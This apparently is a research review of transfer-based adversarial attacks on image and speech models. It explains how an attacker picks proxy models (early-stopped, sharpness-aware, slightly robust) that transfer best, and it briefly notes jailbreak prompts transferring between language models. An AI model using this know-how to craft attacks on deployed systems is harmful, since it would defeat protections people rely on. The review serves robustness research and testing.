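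Part of the 4.5 points may come from one proxy being more accurate than the other. The targets were trained on Common Voice, which volunteers record in all sorts of conditions. Audiobooks are cleaner and have fewer speakers, so a proxy trained only on them would probably make more mistakes on the Common Voice recordings used in the test. Nafez and colleagues do not report the two proxies' error rates on ordinary speech, so their comparison cannot separate the benefit of shared data from the benefit of greater accuracy.

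## The case that undertrained, simple or mildly robust models make better proxies

An attacker uses a proxy to find a change to the input that would raise the loss of almost any model that does the same task. Developers usually train a classifier for ordinary use until its performance on held-out data stops improving. Long training and high capacity may make it a worse proxy, by adding sharp bends to its loss that other networks do not share. If so, the attacker should prefer a proxy that is simpler, less fully trained or slightly hardened against attack, even if it is a little less accurate.

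### Simpler versions of the same classifier

Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained two versions of each kind, one with strong regularization and one with weak regularization or none. They chose settings that gave the two versions similar accuracy, so that any difference in transfer would come from complexity rather than accuracy. They trained proxies and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and ran the experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

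The proxies were five kinds of classifier: three with straight decision boundaries, one older type with curved boundaries, and a small neural network. For all five, the simpler version produced better attacks, and the reported significance levels imply that it did so in all ten runs. In a second task, Android malware detection, the attacker disguised malicious apps by adding features to them. The simpler version of each classifier produced better attacks in at least nine of the ten runs.

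Simple proxies also needed little training data. When Demontis and colleagues trained them on about 1,200 digit images, a fifth of the full set, the attacks worked about as well as with the full set.

These were small models (the neural network had two hidden layers of 50 units), but the result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that attacks from smaller image classifiers tended to transfer better. It does not extend to poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the target's training data instead of its inputs. For these attacks, the best proxy generally had about as much regularization as the target. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss surface in poisoning is fairly stable whichever proxy the attacker uses, so a simple proxy adds little stability and alignment with the target matters more.

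### Stopping the training early

Stopping a proxy's training early is a way to make it less specialized with less compute. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five image architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a copy after each one. They call a copy undertrained if it was saved before the copy with the lowest loss on held-out images. The table shows how accurate five separately trained targets remained under attacks from a ResNet18 proxy, so lower figures mean better transfer. Without an attack, the targets were 94 to 96% accurate.

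| Target | Fully trained proxy | Undertrained proxy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| SENet18 | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 26.6% | 5.6% |

Guessing at random among ten categories would give 10% accuracy, so attacks from the undertrained proxy pushed the targets away from the right answer almost every time, rather than just confusing them. The figures slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch after seeing the results. But for nearly all their attacks, the same epoch was best against every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models.

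On ImageNet the gains were smaller and less consistent. With DenseNet121 as the proxy, early stopping cut a ResNet18 target's accuracy under attack from 17.1% to 5.3%. With the roles swapped, the target's accuracy fell only from 15.1% to 12.6%, and early stopping did not consistently improve a MobileNetV2 proxy.

Gradient alignment and loss curvature help explain why transfer improved and then declined during training. The alignment between the proxy's gradients and the targets' jumped after epoch 30, when transfer improved, but in many cases it did not fall much afterwards, so it can explain the improvement but not the decline. The curvature of the loss fits the decline, since it was at a low point when transfer peaked and higher by the end of training. MobileNetV2, which benefited least from early stopping, was the only architecture without this dip in curvature.

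The effect of momentum also supports this. An attack with momentum keeps some of its previous direction at each step, which carries it past small local peaks in the proxy's loss. With the fully trained ResNet18 as the proxy, momentum lowered the accuracy of the ResNet18 target from 22.4% to 15.6%. With the undertrained copy as the proxy, the target's accuracy was 2.2% with or without momentum, apparently because the copy's loss had few small peaks for the attack to get stuck on.

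### Flat regions and the learning rate

Several researchers had suggested that early stopping produces better proxies because a network learns robust features first and fragile ones later, so stopping early leaves it with a higher share of robust features. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested this in *Going Further*, using altered versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had made, one containing mostly robust features and others mostly fragile ones. If the explanation were right, a proxy trained on fragile features should get better throughout its training, while one trained on robust features should get worse. Instead, both peaked partway through and then declined, much like a proxy trained on the original pictures. They also tested an ordinary proxy against targets trained on each kind of feature, and the same epoch worked best against both.

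The learning rate, which sets how far the network's parameters move at each update, did predict when transfer peaked. Developers often cut it sharply once or twice during training. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Gubri and colleagues cut it at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer to each of ten targets peaked between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the cut to a different epoch, the peak moved with it. When they never cut the learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak. So the best time to take a proxy from training is just after the learning rate is cut, not after a fixed number of epochs.

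The sharpness of the training loss also dropped at each cut. Sharpness here means how much the loss rises when the network's weights, rather than its input, change slightly. Gubri and colleagues compare training to a descent into a valley. While the steps are large, the network bounces between the valley's sides. After the cut it moves down towards the floor, and if training continues it sinks into a deep, narrow hole that is specific to that training run.

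This account predicts that a network which avoids such holes should make a good proxy even after complete training. Gubri and colleagues tested the prediction with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters w whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Instead of L(w), it tries to

minimize the largest value of L(w + v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. The table gives untargeted success rates from a ResNet-50 proxy, averaged over ten targets, for pictures that all the targets had classified correctly. For the early-stopped proxy, Gubri and colleagues chose the epoch using a separate set of models, which avoids the bias in Miller and Vosoughi's figures.

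| Proxy's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, complete | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial, with tiny perturbations | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| Sharpness-aware with large neighbourhoods, complete | 85.5% | 48.8% |

The fully trained sharpness-aware proxy beat the early-stopped one by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 29 on ImageNet. Long training is therefore not harmful in itself, and early stopping looks like a crude way to get some of the benefit of sharpness-aware training. Early stopping gained only about two points on ImageNet and gave no clear benefit against two vision transformers.

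An attacker can search too widely for flat regions. In the first version of their paper, Gubri and colleagues varied the size of the neighbourhood on CIFAR-10. As it grew, the average success rate rose from 56.6% to 85.9% and then fell to about 64%. Regularization doesn't always help either. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, and Gubri and colleagues found that transfer got worse when the proxy was trained with more of it than the target. Demontis and colleagues had found weight decay useful, but they compared some weight decay with none and used a far smaller network, so both results can be right.

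Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why flatness in the parameters helps an attack that changes only the input. In their experiments, sharpness-aware training made the loss somewhat smoother with respect to the input, though much less so than methods that penalize input gradients directly. It also aligned the proxy's gradients better with those of other models. The average cosine between the proxy's gradient and that of an ordinary VGG16 target rose from 0.141 to 0.196, and in a wider comparison no other single method improved alignment with models from every kind of training. Separately trained networks may resemble each other more in flat regions.

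Zhang and colleagues also gave a sharpness-aware proxy further ordinary training, then attacked several snapshots from this extra training together. Using several snapshots normally helps an attack, but here the success rate against a ResNet-50 fell from 76.8% to 70.8%, presumably because ordinary training had moved the proxy out of its flat region.

### Slightly robust proxies

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes adversarial training with very small perturbations to make better proxies. This training removes features that even a tiny change can reverse, but leaves features that an attacker can still alter with a larger perturbation.

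Gubri and colleagues tested the ImageNet model that Springer and colleagues had used. Attacks made with it transferred 49.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for an ordinary proxy. The sharpness-aware proxy had a similar average, but the per-target results in the first version of *Going Further* show that the two proxies did well against different targets.

| Target | Ordinary proxy | Slightly robust proxy | Sharpness-aware proxy |
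|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (same architecture) | 44.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| VGG19 | 16.2% | 48.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception v3 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 20.5% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.0% |

The slightly robust proxy did worse against the target that shared its architecture but far better against the transformer. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's design might reasonably prefer it, although on CIFAR-10 it did worse than an ordinary proxy whose training was stopped early.

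Zhang and colleagues then trained proxies with progressively larger adversarial perturbations, using CIFAR-10 and a ten-category subset of ImageNet. On both datasets, transfer first rose and then fell. Their measurements suggest that the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment at first, but that the loss continues after the gain has mostly stopped. Curvature dropped steeply with the first small amounts of adversarial training and soon changed little, while alignment with ordinary targets declined more gradually but kept declining.

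The best strength of adversarial training depended on the dataset and the attack's perturbation budget, and in some conditions the training barely helped. The table compares an ordinary proxy with an adversarially trained one at three budgets, each twice the one before.

| Budget | DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10: ordinary → adversarially trained | MobileNetV2 on ImageNet subset: ordinary → adversarially trained |
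|---|---|---|
| Small | 70.7% → 65.3% | 7.6% → 15.3% |
| Medium | 93.0% → 92.2% | 18.3% → 59.3% |
| Large | 98.6% → 98.6% | 49.3% → 97.5% |

Attacks from an ordinary proxy already fooled DenseNet121 so often that there was little room for improvement. Against MobileNetV2, the adversarially trained proxy's gain in percentage points was greatest at the larger budgets. This agrees with the theory, in which smoothness matters more the further the attack moves the input. Across all their proxies, Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between smoothness and success was higher at the largest budget than at the smallest for all eight targets. Against a ResNet-50, for example, it rose from 0.54 to 0.75, while the correlation between alignment and success fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

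Smoothness alone is a poor guide, however. Penalizing input gradients produced the smoothest models, but on CIFAR-10 attacks from these models usually transferred less well than attacks from sharpness-aware ones. On the ImageNet subset, the order reversed. Combining the two approaches generally produced the best proxies. At the middle budget, attacks on MobileNetV2 succeeded 42.3% of the time with sharpness-aware training, 67.6% with one type of gradient penalty, and 73.1% with both. Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose a strongly regularized proxy therefore works only if the regularization does not turn the proxy's gradients away from the target's.

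### Randomness during the attack

A related result comes from speech recognition. Dropout randomly switches off part of a network at each step. Developers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. Olivier and colleagues found that leaving it on while building the attack helped the attack transfer. The proxy's weights stay the same, so it has not learned anything new or become more accurate. But each gradient comes from a slightly different version of the network, so a perturbation that depends on the quirks of one version will not survive the next step.

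Gubri and colleagues tested a comparable method on images, randomly varying the proxy's internal connections during the attack. This raised the average success rate from 17.8% to 27.8% with an ordinary ImageNet proxy, and from 48.8% to 52.8% with a sharpness-aware one. The second gain may be smaller because the sharpness-aware network had fewer quirks to average out. The ordinary proxy with random variation still did far worse than the sharpness-aware proxy without it, so an attacker can't fully make up for a badly chosen proxy by changing how they use it.

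### Strongly defended proxies

The largest recent comparison, by Awad and colleagues, seems to find that strongly defended models make good proxies, the opposite of what we would expect if too much adversarial training harmed a proxy. They trained 36 architectures adversarially on ImageNet. For the main transfer test, they used four small architectures as proxies, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and attacked sixteen larger targets, half of them adversarially trained. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures again mean better transfer.

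| Proxy | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained proxies did better than ordinary ones by about six percentage points against ordinary targets and 35 against defended ones, so most of their advantage depends on the target's own defence. Adversarial training protects a model fairly well against attacks from ordinary proxies but badly against attacks from proxies that were also adversarially trained.

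Zhang and colleagues found the same thing on CIFAR-10. An ordinary proxy fooled a mildly defended VGG16 51.3% of the time and a more strongly defended one 22.5% of the time. Proxies with the same adversarial training as the target succeeded 77.0% and 69.6% of the time. Their gradients were also better aligned, with an average cosine similarity to an adversarially trained target of 0.178 for an adversarially trained proxy and 0.131 for an ordinary one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also reports weaknesses shared within families of robust models. Robust models seem to have become more alike, so the better transfer from robust proxies partly reflects how closely they resemble their targets.

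The large budget probably contributes as well, because smooth proxies have their greatest advantage at large budgets. Awad and colleagues used a budget equal to the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested, and four times the one Gubri and colleagues used for their main figures. At Zhang and colleagues' smallest budget, adversarial training improved transfer against some ordinary CIFAR-10 targets and reduced it against others. The modest advantage that Awad and colleagues found against ordinary targets might therefore shrink or disappear at a smaller budget.

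Their result is also consistent with transfer rising and then falling. Comparing adversarial training with none gives only two points on that curve, and a proxy well past the peak can still be better than an ordinary one.

The curve is also compatible with *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which found no consistent link between robustness and transfer among ten defended models. That comparison did not cover the step from no robustness to a little, where Zhang and colleagues found the improvement. If transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases, a linear correlation could also be close to zero even though robustness strongly affects transfer. And with only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant by the usual test. Still, the study gives an attacker no reason to look for the most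 robust model available.

Early stopping also seems to have no benefit once a model is robust. Miller and Vosoughi found none when they tried it on two adversarially trained ResNet18 models. Adversarial training may already have removed the sharp bends that early stopping avoids.

### How accurate an undertrained proxy is

The undertrained image proxies had already gained most of their accuracy when they transferred best, so these results don't flatly contradict the case for accurate proxies. Gubri and colleagues' early-stopped CIFAR-10 proxy came from epoch 54 of 150. A plot in the first version of the paper puts the model's accuracy between 97% and 100% from epoch 50 on. The plot covers only pictures that all the targets classified correctly, which are easier than average, so the proxy's accuracy on all pictures must have been lower. On these easier pictures, the remaining training can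 have added only about three percentage points of accuracy, while the success rate of attacks fell from 70% to 56%.

Miller and Vosoughi report accuracy only for their fully trained proxies, which classified 92 to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. By their definition, an undertrained proxy has a higher loss on held-out images, but loss also depends on the network's confidence and can be noticeably higher when accuracy is only slightly lower.

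The other methods affect accuracy to different degrees. A ResNet-18 trained with large flat neighbourhoods was 67.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. With a smaller neighbourhood, its accuracy rose to 70.3%, and its attacks still transferred better than the ordinary model's. Strong adversarial training lowers accuracy much more. Miller and Vosoughi's robust ResNet18 models were about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 94% for the ordinary one.

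All this is compatible with an accuracy threshold, above which an attacker can give up a little accuracy for smoother or better-aligned gradients.

The speech recognizer fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed speech was far less accurate than the copy fine-tuned on 960 hours, and it was undertrained in a different way from an image proxy stopped early. An image proxy stopped at epoch 54 has been trained on every picture 54 times but has not settled into its final state. The one-hour recognizer was trained on only about a thousandth of the labelled speech, however long that training lasted. Demontis and colleagues' proxies worked well with a fifth of the data, but learning to tell 8s from 9s takes far fewer examples than learning to spell English.

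To repeat the image experiments fairly for speech, researchers would save copies of one recognizer at different points while training it on all 960 hours, then use each copy as the proxy in attacks on the same target. If early stopping works for speech as it does for images, the best proxy would be a copy saved shortly after a cut in the learning rate, with an error rate only slightly above the finished model's 3.4%.

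## Whether accuracy or training data predicts transfer better

Among accurate models, how a proxy was trained predicts transfer better than its accuracy does. Sharing training data with the target seems to matter less than the amount of data the proxy learned from and the training method. Few experiments compare these predictors directly, so most of the evidence comes from proxies that happen to match in accuracy or in data.

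### Two recognizers with the same error rate

In the speech experiment that varied the hours of fine-tuning, accuracy and labelled data rose together, so differences in transfer can't be attributed to either alone. Olivier and colleagues also compared two proxies with the same architecture and similar accuracy. One was the pretrained Wav2Vec2 Base model, fine-tuned on 10 hours of transcribed speech, with a WER of 11.1%. The other was trained from scratch on all 960 transcribed hours of LibriSpeech and reached a WER of 11.3%.

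Both networks were trained on the same recordings, since the pretraining used the same 960 hours without transcripts. The table shows the success of their targeted attacks, measured by character, against two Wav2Vec2 Large models that were also trained to transcribe speech using those 960 hours.

| Proxy | WER | Against the pretrained Large model | Against the Large model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
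| Base, pretrained, 10 transcribed hours | 11.1% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Base, from scratch, 960 transcribed hours | 11.3% | 2.4% | 22.9% |

Each proxy did better against the target whose training resembled its own. If accuracy decided transfer, the two proxies would have done about equally well against each target. But the scores are too low to prove much. An unrelated sentence typically scores 15 to 20%, so 13.5% and 2.4% are both failures, and the gap between them may come from something trivial, such as the length of the garbled transcripts. Only the 22.9% counts as a partial success, and even that attack scored zero when measured by word.

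The 2.4% figure counts against the simple claim that attacks transfer whenever the proxy and target share training data. That proxy and its target had learned from the same recordings and transcripts, and the attack still failed completely.

Low accuracy seems to rule a proxy out. None of the six proxies with error rates above 6% scored more than 20.4% against a pretrained recognizer with different starting weights. One of the six, a Wav2Vec2 Large model pretrained on Common Voice, had a WER of 7.7% on LibriSpeech. Its attacks scored 9.1% against the Wav2Vec2 Large model pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, while attacks in the other direction scored 56.7%.

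The overlap between two models' training data is the same whichever one is the proxy, so it can't explain that asymmetry. Accuracy might, since the audiobook model's WER is only about 2%, but the Common Voice model may just be easier to fool. Accuracy and training data are also hard to separate here. A recognizer trained on volunteers' short recordings probably makes more mistakes on audiobooks because they differ from its training data.

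### Seven accurate recognizers

Among accurate recognizers, the error rate predicts transfer much less well. Seven of the proxies learned to transcribe from the same labelled data, the full 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The table lists them by WER without a language model, because the attack uses only the network. The fourth column gives each proxy's targeted success by character, averaged over the other six models. The last column gives its success against the Common Voice model, which was pretrained on different data from all seven.

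| Proxy | WER | Pretraining audio | Average against the other six | Against the Common Voice model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | 2.0% | 60,000 hours | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| HuBERT Large | 2.1% | 60,000 hours | 66.0% | 46.9% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 2.2% | 60,000 hours | 46.3% | 56.7% |
| Data2Vec Large | 2.2% | 960 hours | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 2.8% | 960 hours | 32.6% | 27.8% |
| Data2Vec Base | 3.2% | 960 hours | 18.1% | 19.2% |
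| Wav2Vec2 Base | 3.4% | 960 hours | 31.8% | 27.4% |

Differences of 0.1 points in WER are not meaningful here, because Olivier and colleagues retrained the last layer of every proxy on an hour of speech, so the copies they attacked may have had slightly different error rates.

HuBERT Large and Data2Vec Large are practically equal in accuracy, but as proxies their average success rates are 66.0% and 24.4%, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. HuBERT had over sixty times as much pretraining audio and a different pretraining method, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

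Four of the seven proxies were pretrained on the same 960 hours of recordings. Data2Vec Large is the most accurate of them, but Wav2Vec2 Large was the better proxy against four of their five shared targets, including Data2Vec Base, which has the same pretraining method as Data2Vec Large. Similarly, Wav2Vec2 Base is slightly less accurate than Data2Vec Base but was the better proxy against every pretrained target they shared, including Data2Vec Large. The correlation between accuracy and average success is about 0.64 across all seven proxies but close to zero among these four.

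Accuracy and pretraining data together leave a lot about transfer unexplained. HuBERT Large and the better-trained Wav2Vec2 Large have the same size, the same pretraining audio and almost the same WER. As a proxy, HuBERT was ahead by 11 to 32 points against the five other models in the group, but behind by about 10 against the Common Voice model. The pretraining method presumably explains some of this difference, although the comparison has only one trained network of that size for each method.

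HuBERT XLarge is at least as accurate as HuBERT Large and has the same pretraining data, but it was a worse proxy against all six targets they shared, by 7 to 25 points. It has about three times as many parameters, which fits the finding by Wu, Zhu and colleagues that larger image classifiers tend to be worse proxies. The attack also scored lower on HuBERT XLarge itself (87.7%) than on HuBERT Large (97.0%). This can't fully explain the gap, because attacks made on the less accurate Wav2Vec2 Large transferred better than those made on Data2Vec Large, even though they scored only 67.1% on Wav2Vec2 Large itself, compared with 94.5% on Data2Vec Large.

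The Common Voice column shows the effect of training data most clearly, because the target is the same in every row. The proxies with 60,000 hours of pretraining scored 40 to 57%, and those with 960 hours scored 19 to 28%. None shared pretraining data with the target, so overlap can't explain the difference. Perhaps a network trained on more speakers and recording conditions relies less on the quirks of one collection.

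The proxies with more pretraining were also generally more accurate. However, the amount of pretraining data is more likely than accuracy to explain why one of the two Wav2Vec2 Large models scored twice as high as the other. These models differ only in pretraining audio and have error rates of 2.2% and 2.8%. Among the proxies pretrained on 960 hours, a larger gap in error rate, between 2.2% and 3.4%, brought no advantage.

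### Correlations among image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the success of its transferred attacks. They also tested three other predictors. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations for each of the four, across eight targets and three perturbation budgets.

| Property | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.26 | 0.29 |
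| How often the attack fools the proxy | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Smoothness | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Gradient alignment with the target | 0.59 | 0.92 |

Gradient alignment was the best single predictor in 22 of the 24 cases. Smoothness did better in the other two, both at the largest budget. Smoothness and alignment together explained 69 to 92% of the variation in success.

The low correlations for accuracy are less damning than they look, because the proxies hardly differed in accuracy. The regularized ones ranged only from 90.1 to 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.6 to 96.9% on the ImageNet subset. A narrow range makes any correlation small, even when the effect is real. If each extra point of accuracy adds b points to the success rate, the proxies' accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and unrelated influences on success have a standard deviation of u, the correlation is

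r = bs / √(b²s² + u²).

Suppose b is 2 and u is 20. With s = 1.5, which is plausible for proxies with accuracies between 90 and 95%, the correlation is only 0.15. With s = 10 it would be 0.71, although accuracy has the same effect in both cases. How often the attack fools the proxy may also correlate weakly with transfer because it varies little, since a good attack fools nearly every proxy nearly every time. Smoothness and alignment varied much more.

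A smaller test by Zhang and colleagues covers a wider range of accuracy. They used four public vision transformers as proxies, two with standard training and two with sharpness-aware training, which looks for flat regions of the loss. The least accurate model (sharpness-aware, 73.7% on ImageNet) was a better proxy than the most accurate (standard, 84.5%) against all six targets, by 10 to 19 points. For each architecture, the sharpness-aware version was less accurate than the standard one but transferred better to every target.

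The training data also differed. The standard transformers were pretrained on a much larger image collection, then trained on ImageNet with strong data augmentation, while the sharpness-aware ones were trained on ImageNet alone. The proxies with more pretraining data were worse, the opposite of the pattern in speech. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the augmentation made the standard models' gradients less similar to those of other networks, but this test changed the data, the augmentation and the training method together, so it can't isolate the effect of augmentation.

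Gradient alignment correlates highly with transfer and explains it well after the fact, but an attacker can't measure alignment with an unknown target. To choose a proxy model in advance, the attacker needs to know which kinds of training produce good alignment.

### Targets trained on altered pictures

If similar training data produces good alignment, an attacker should copy whatever the target's developer did to the data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 proxies and VGG16 targets. They trained six targets on altered data and attacked each with three proxies: an ordinary one, one whose training matched the target's, and one trained on unaltered pictures to be smooth and well aligned. They trained the third with a combination of sharpness-aware training and a penalty on input gradients. The table gives untargeted success rates.

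| Target's training | Ordinary proxy | Matching proxy | Smooth, well-aligned proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 76.3% | 79.1% | 97.0% |
| CutMix | 79.5% | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 54.4% | 94.5% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% |
| Mild adversarial training | 51.3% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 22.5% | 69.6% | 47.1% |

In three of the four augmentation tests, proxies trained with the target's augmentation made attacks 15 to 26 points less successful than proxies trained without it, even though the matched proxies and targets had learned from the same CIFAR-10 images. Matching helped a lot only when the target had gone through adversarial training, and it beat the smooth proxy only with the stronger version of that training.

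Alignment also failed to predict the Mixup result. The matching proxy's gradients had an average cosine of 0.160 with the target's, and the ordinary proxy's only 0.038, but the ordinary proxy was more successful. Mixup generally made the CIFAR-10 proxies less smooth, so the matching proxy's gradient may have pointed in a better direction at the original picture but become less useful as the attack moved away from it. Alignment predicts transfer well across many proxies, but the better-aligned of two proxies can still transfer worse when they differ in smoothness.

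The smooth proxy was trained only on unaltered pictures, yet on all four augmented targets it beat the proxy trained with the target's own alterations, by 18 to 50 points. For these targets, knowing how to train a smooth and well-aligned proxy helped far more than knowing how the developer had altered the data.

### How much depends on chance

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can still differ, because training usually starts from random parameters. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) tested how much this matters. The researchers trained 102 copies of one image classifier on CIFAR-10, identical except for their starting parameters. They used two as proxies and the other 100 as targets. On each proxy, they made 100 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. Each altered picture from one proxy had a counterpart from the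 other, made with the same attack settings.

Katzir and Elovici then counted how often both proxies in a pair had the same result against a target, whether success or failure. The proxies agreed 82% of the time for targeted attacks and 80% for untargeted ones. Most of that agreement came from attacks that failed with both proxies. Excluding altered pictures that fooled no target lowered agreement to 14% and 27%, respectively.

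Both figures can be right. Suppose that in 100 pairs of attacks, one from each proxy, both attacks fail in 79 pairs, both succeed in 3, and only one succeeds in 18. The proxies agree on 82 of the 100 pairs, but on only 3 of the 21 (14%) in which at least one attack succeeds.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that nobody can reliably predict whether a particular adversarial input will fool a target without knowing the target's parameters. Their method probably exaggerates the problem, because the attack produced inputs very close to the proxy's decision boundary, which are the least likely to transfer. The finding is also about single inputs, not average transfer rates. Two proxies can succeed on different pictures and still have the same transfer rate, so a prediction about one picture could fail by chance even if one kind of proxy is better on average.

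Chance affects averages too, but usually less. Over Zhang and colleagues' three training runs, the ordinary CIFAR-10 proxy's success rate against a ResNet-50 had an error bar of plus or minus 3.4 points. But the error bar was much larger for one type of gradient penalty on the ImageNet subset, where success against MobileNetV2 was 65.2%, plus or minus 16.4 points.

Olivier and colleagues had only one copy of each pretrained recognizer, so the 7-point difference between the two HuBERT models against the Common Voice target could be luck. The 42-point difference between the averages of HuBERT Large and Data2Vec Large is very unlikely to be. In the TransferBreaker experiments, using the target's own training data added about 4.5 points in all four comparisons, and this repetition makes the small effect more convincing.

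### Similar internal representations

Several recent papers try to predict transfer from how similarly two networks represent their inputs. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, and these lists are the network's internal representations. Comparing them might make it possible to predict transfer without working out whether data, architecture or training method made two models alike.

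*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 image classifiers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs in a test set, then compares two networks' measurements to give a score from 0 to 1. Klause and Bunzel ran 14 attacks between the networks and found no correlation between CKA and transferability that held consistently across networks and attacks.

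A decision tree, a simple prediction program that also received each network's number of layers, did better. For targeted attacks that used no gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true transfer rate, but those attacks succeeded about 94% of the time against almost every network, so there was little variation to predict. For the two basic gradient attacks, whose success varied much more, the tree did worse than guessing the average every time. The number of layers also nearly identifies a network, so the tree may have learned which targets were easy to fool rather than how similarity affects transfer.

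Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about similarity. The CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes a correlation hard to detect, as with accuracy in the image study. The success rates are also strange, because many transferred attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, while attacks made directly on a network averaged 87%. The measure of success may therefore have counted something besides transfer. With those caveats, the old and simple AlexNet was the best proxy for 8 of the 14 attacks, although it is much less accurate than most of the other networks.

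*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) nevertheless proposes using CKA to choose proxies for security tests. It recommends at least one proxy similar to the model under test and one dissimilar to it, to cover a wider range of possible attacks. Choosing varied proxies is sensible, but the paper reports no new experiments, and the earlier results give little reason to expect that CKA will identify the most dangerous proxies.

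*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why similar representations aren't necessary for transfer. Two networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, because a later layer can undo a difference in an earlier one. Suppose one network computes two internal numbers, a and b, and outputs a + b, while another computes 10a and b, and outputs one tenth of the first number plus the second. The two networks give the same output for every input, so their input gradients are identical and any attack on the input transfers perfectly. But their internal numbers differ, and so would the similarities between inputs measured from those numbers.

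Real networks never match this exactly, but similar representations may still be enough for transfer, even if they aren't required. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found this pattern for prompts that get past language models' safeguards. Of 380 model pairs, none with highly similar representations showed weak transfer, while some with dissimilar representations showed strong transfer.

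Networks with different internal representations can still be compared by what they respond to in the input. For defended image models, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes mapping the pixels each model is sensitive to and choosing a proxy whose sensitive pixels form a small, compact set. An attack on that proxy is more likely to change pixels that also matter to related models. This could be a useful alternative to choosing by robustness, since *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no consistent link between robustness and transfer. The attacker can map the proxy's sensitive pixels without access to the target, but has to guess that the target belongs to the same family.

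## How the answer changes with the attacker's goal and the type of target

A proxy that works well for one attack goal can be nearly useless for another. In the 2022 experiment with twelve target recognizers, Olivier and colleagues scored the same recordings for targeted success (making the recognizer write a chosen sentence) and untargeted success (ruining the transcript). On the four targets without self-supervised pretraining, targeted success was only 6 to 8%, but untargeted success was 63 to 91%.

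Untargeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time on each of the other eight targets, so all eight were equally vulnerable to an attacker who only wanted to cause errors. Targeted success rates on those targets ranged from 20 to 81%.

### How precisely the attacker specifies the output

Olivier and colleagues attribute this gap to target precision, meaning how narrowly the attacker specifies the output. Their two tests, one on images and one on speech, support this explanation but don't rule out others.

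In the image test, transfer fell to about chance as the attack had to put more of CIFAR-10's ten categories (k) in a chosen order. With k = 3, the attack might have to make the model rank car first, bird second and frog third for a picture of an aeroplane. The score was the share of the k places that matched, so random rankings would score about 10% for any k.

Changing k also changed how the attack spread the proxy's confidence. When k was 1, the attack pushed the proxy to put all its confidence in one category, but for larger k it divided the confidence at random among the chosen categories. With all ten, the top category would get only about 29% on average and the runner-up 19%. An attack that aims for such low confidence might transfer badly even if only the top category counted, since *SoK* found that confident attacks on speech transferred much better than borderline ones.

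In the speech test, an attack that only added "But" to the transcript transferred between five small recognizers 18% of the time on average. The recognizers differed only in their random seeds. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 11 to 28%, but each rate comes from only 93 recordings, so chance could explain most of that spread.

For comparison, Olivier and colleagues cite the 0% that earlier researchers got with whole sentences. Those researchers attacked an older type of recognizer, so the attacker's goal may not explain the whole difference. A whole-sentence attack on the same five models would have been fairer.

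Targeted success also depends on how likely the target is to output the attacker's sentence. Adding a language model to six of the pretrained targets raised targeted success by 9 to 17 percentage points. The language model corrects misspelled words in the attacker's sentence just as it does in ordinary speech. A component that makes a recognizer more accurate can therefore make it easier to attack, at least when the attacker wants a normal English sentence.

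### The goal can change which proxy is best

Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 proxies with two kinds of penalty on input gradients, one on the gradient of the loss and the other on the gradients of all ten category scores. The table gives success rates at the middle of their three budgets.

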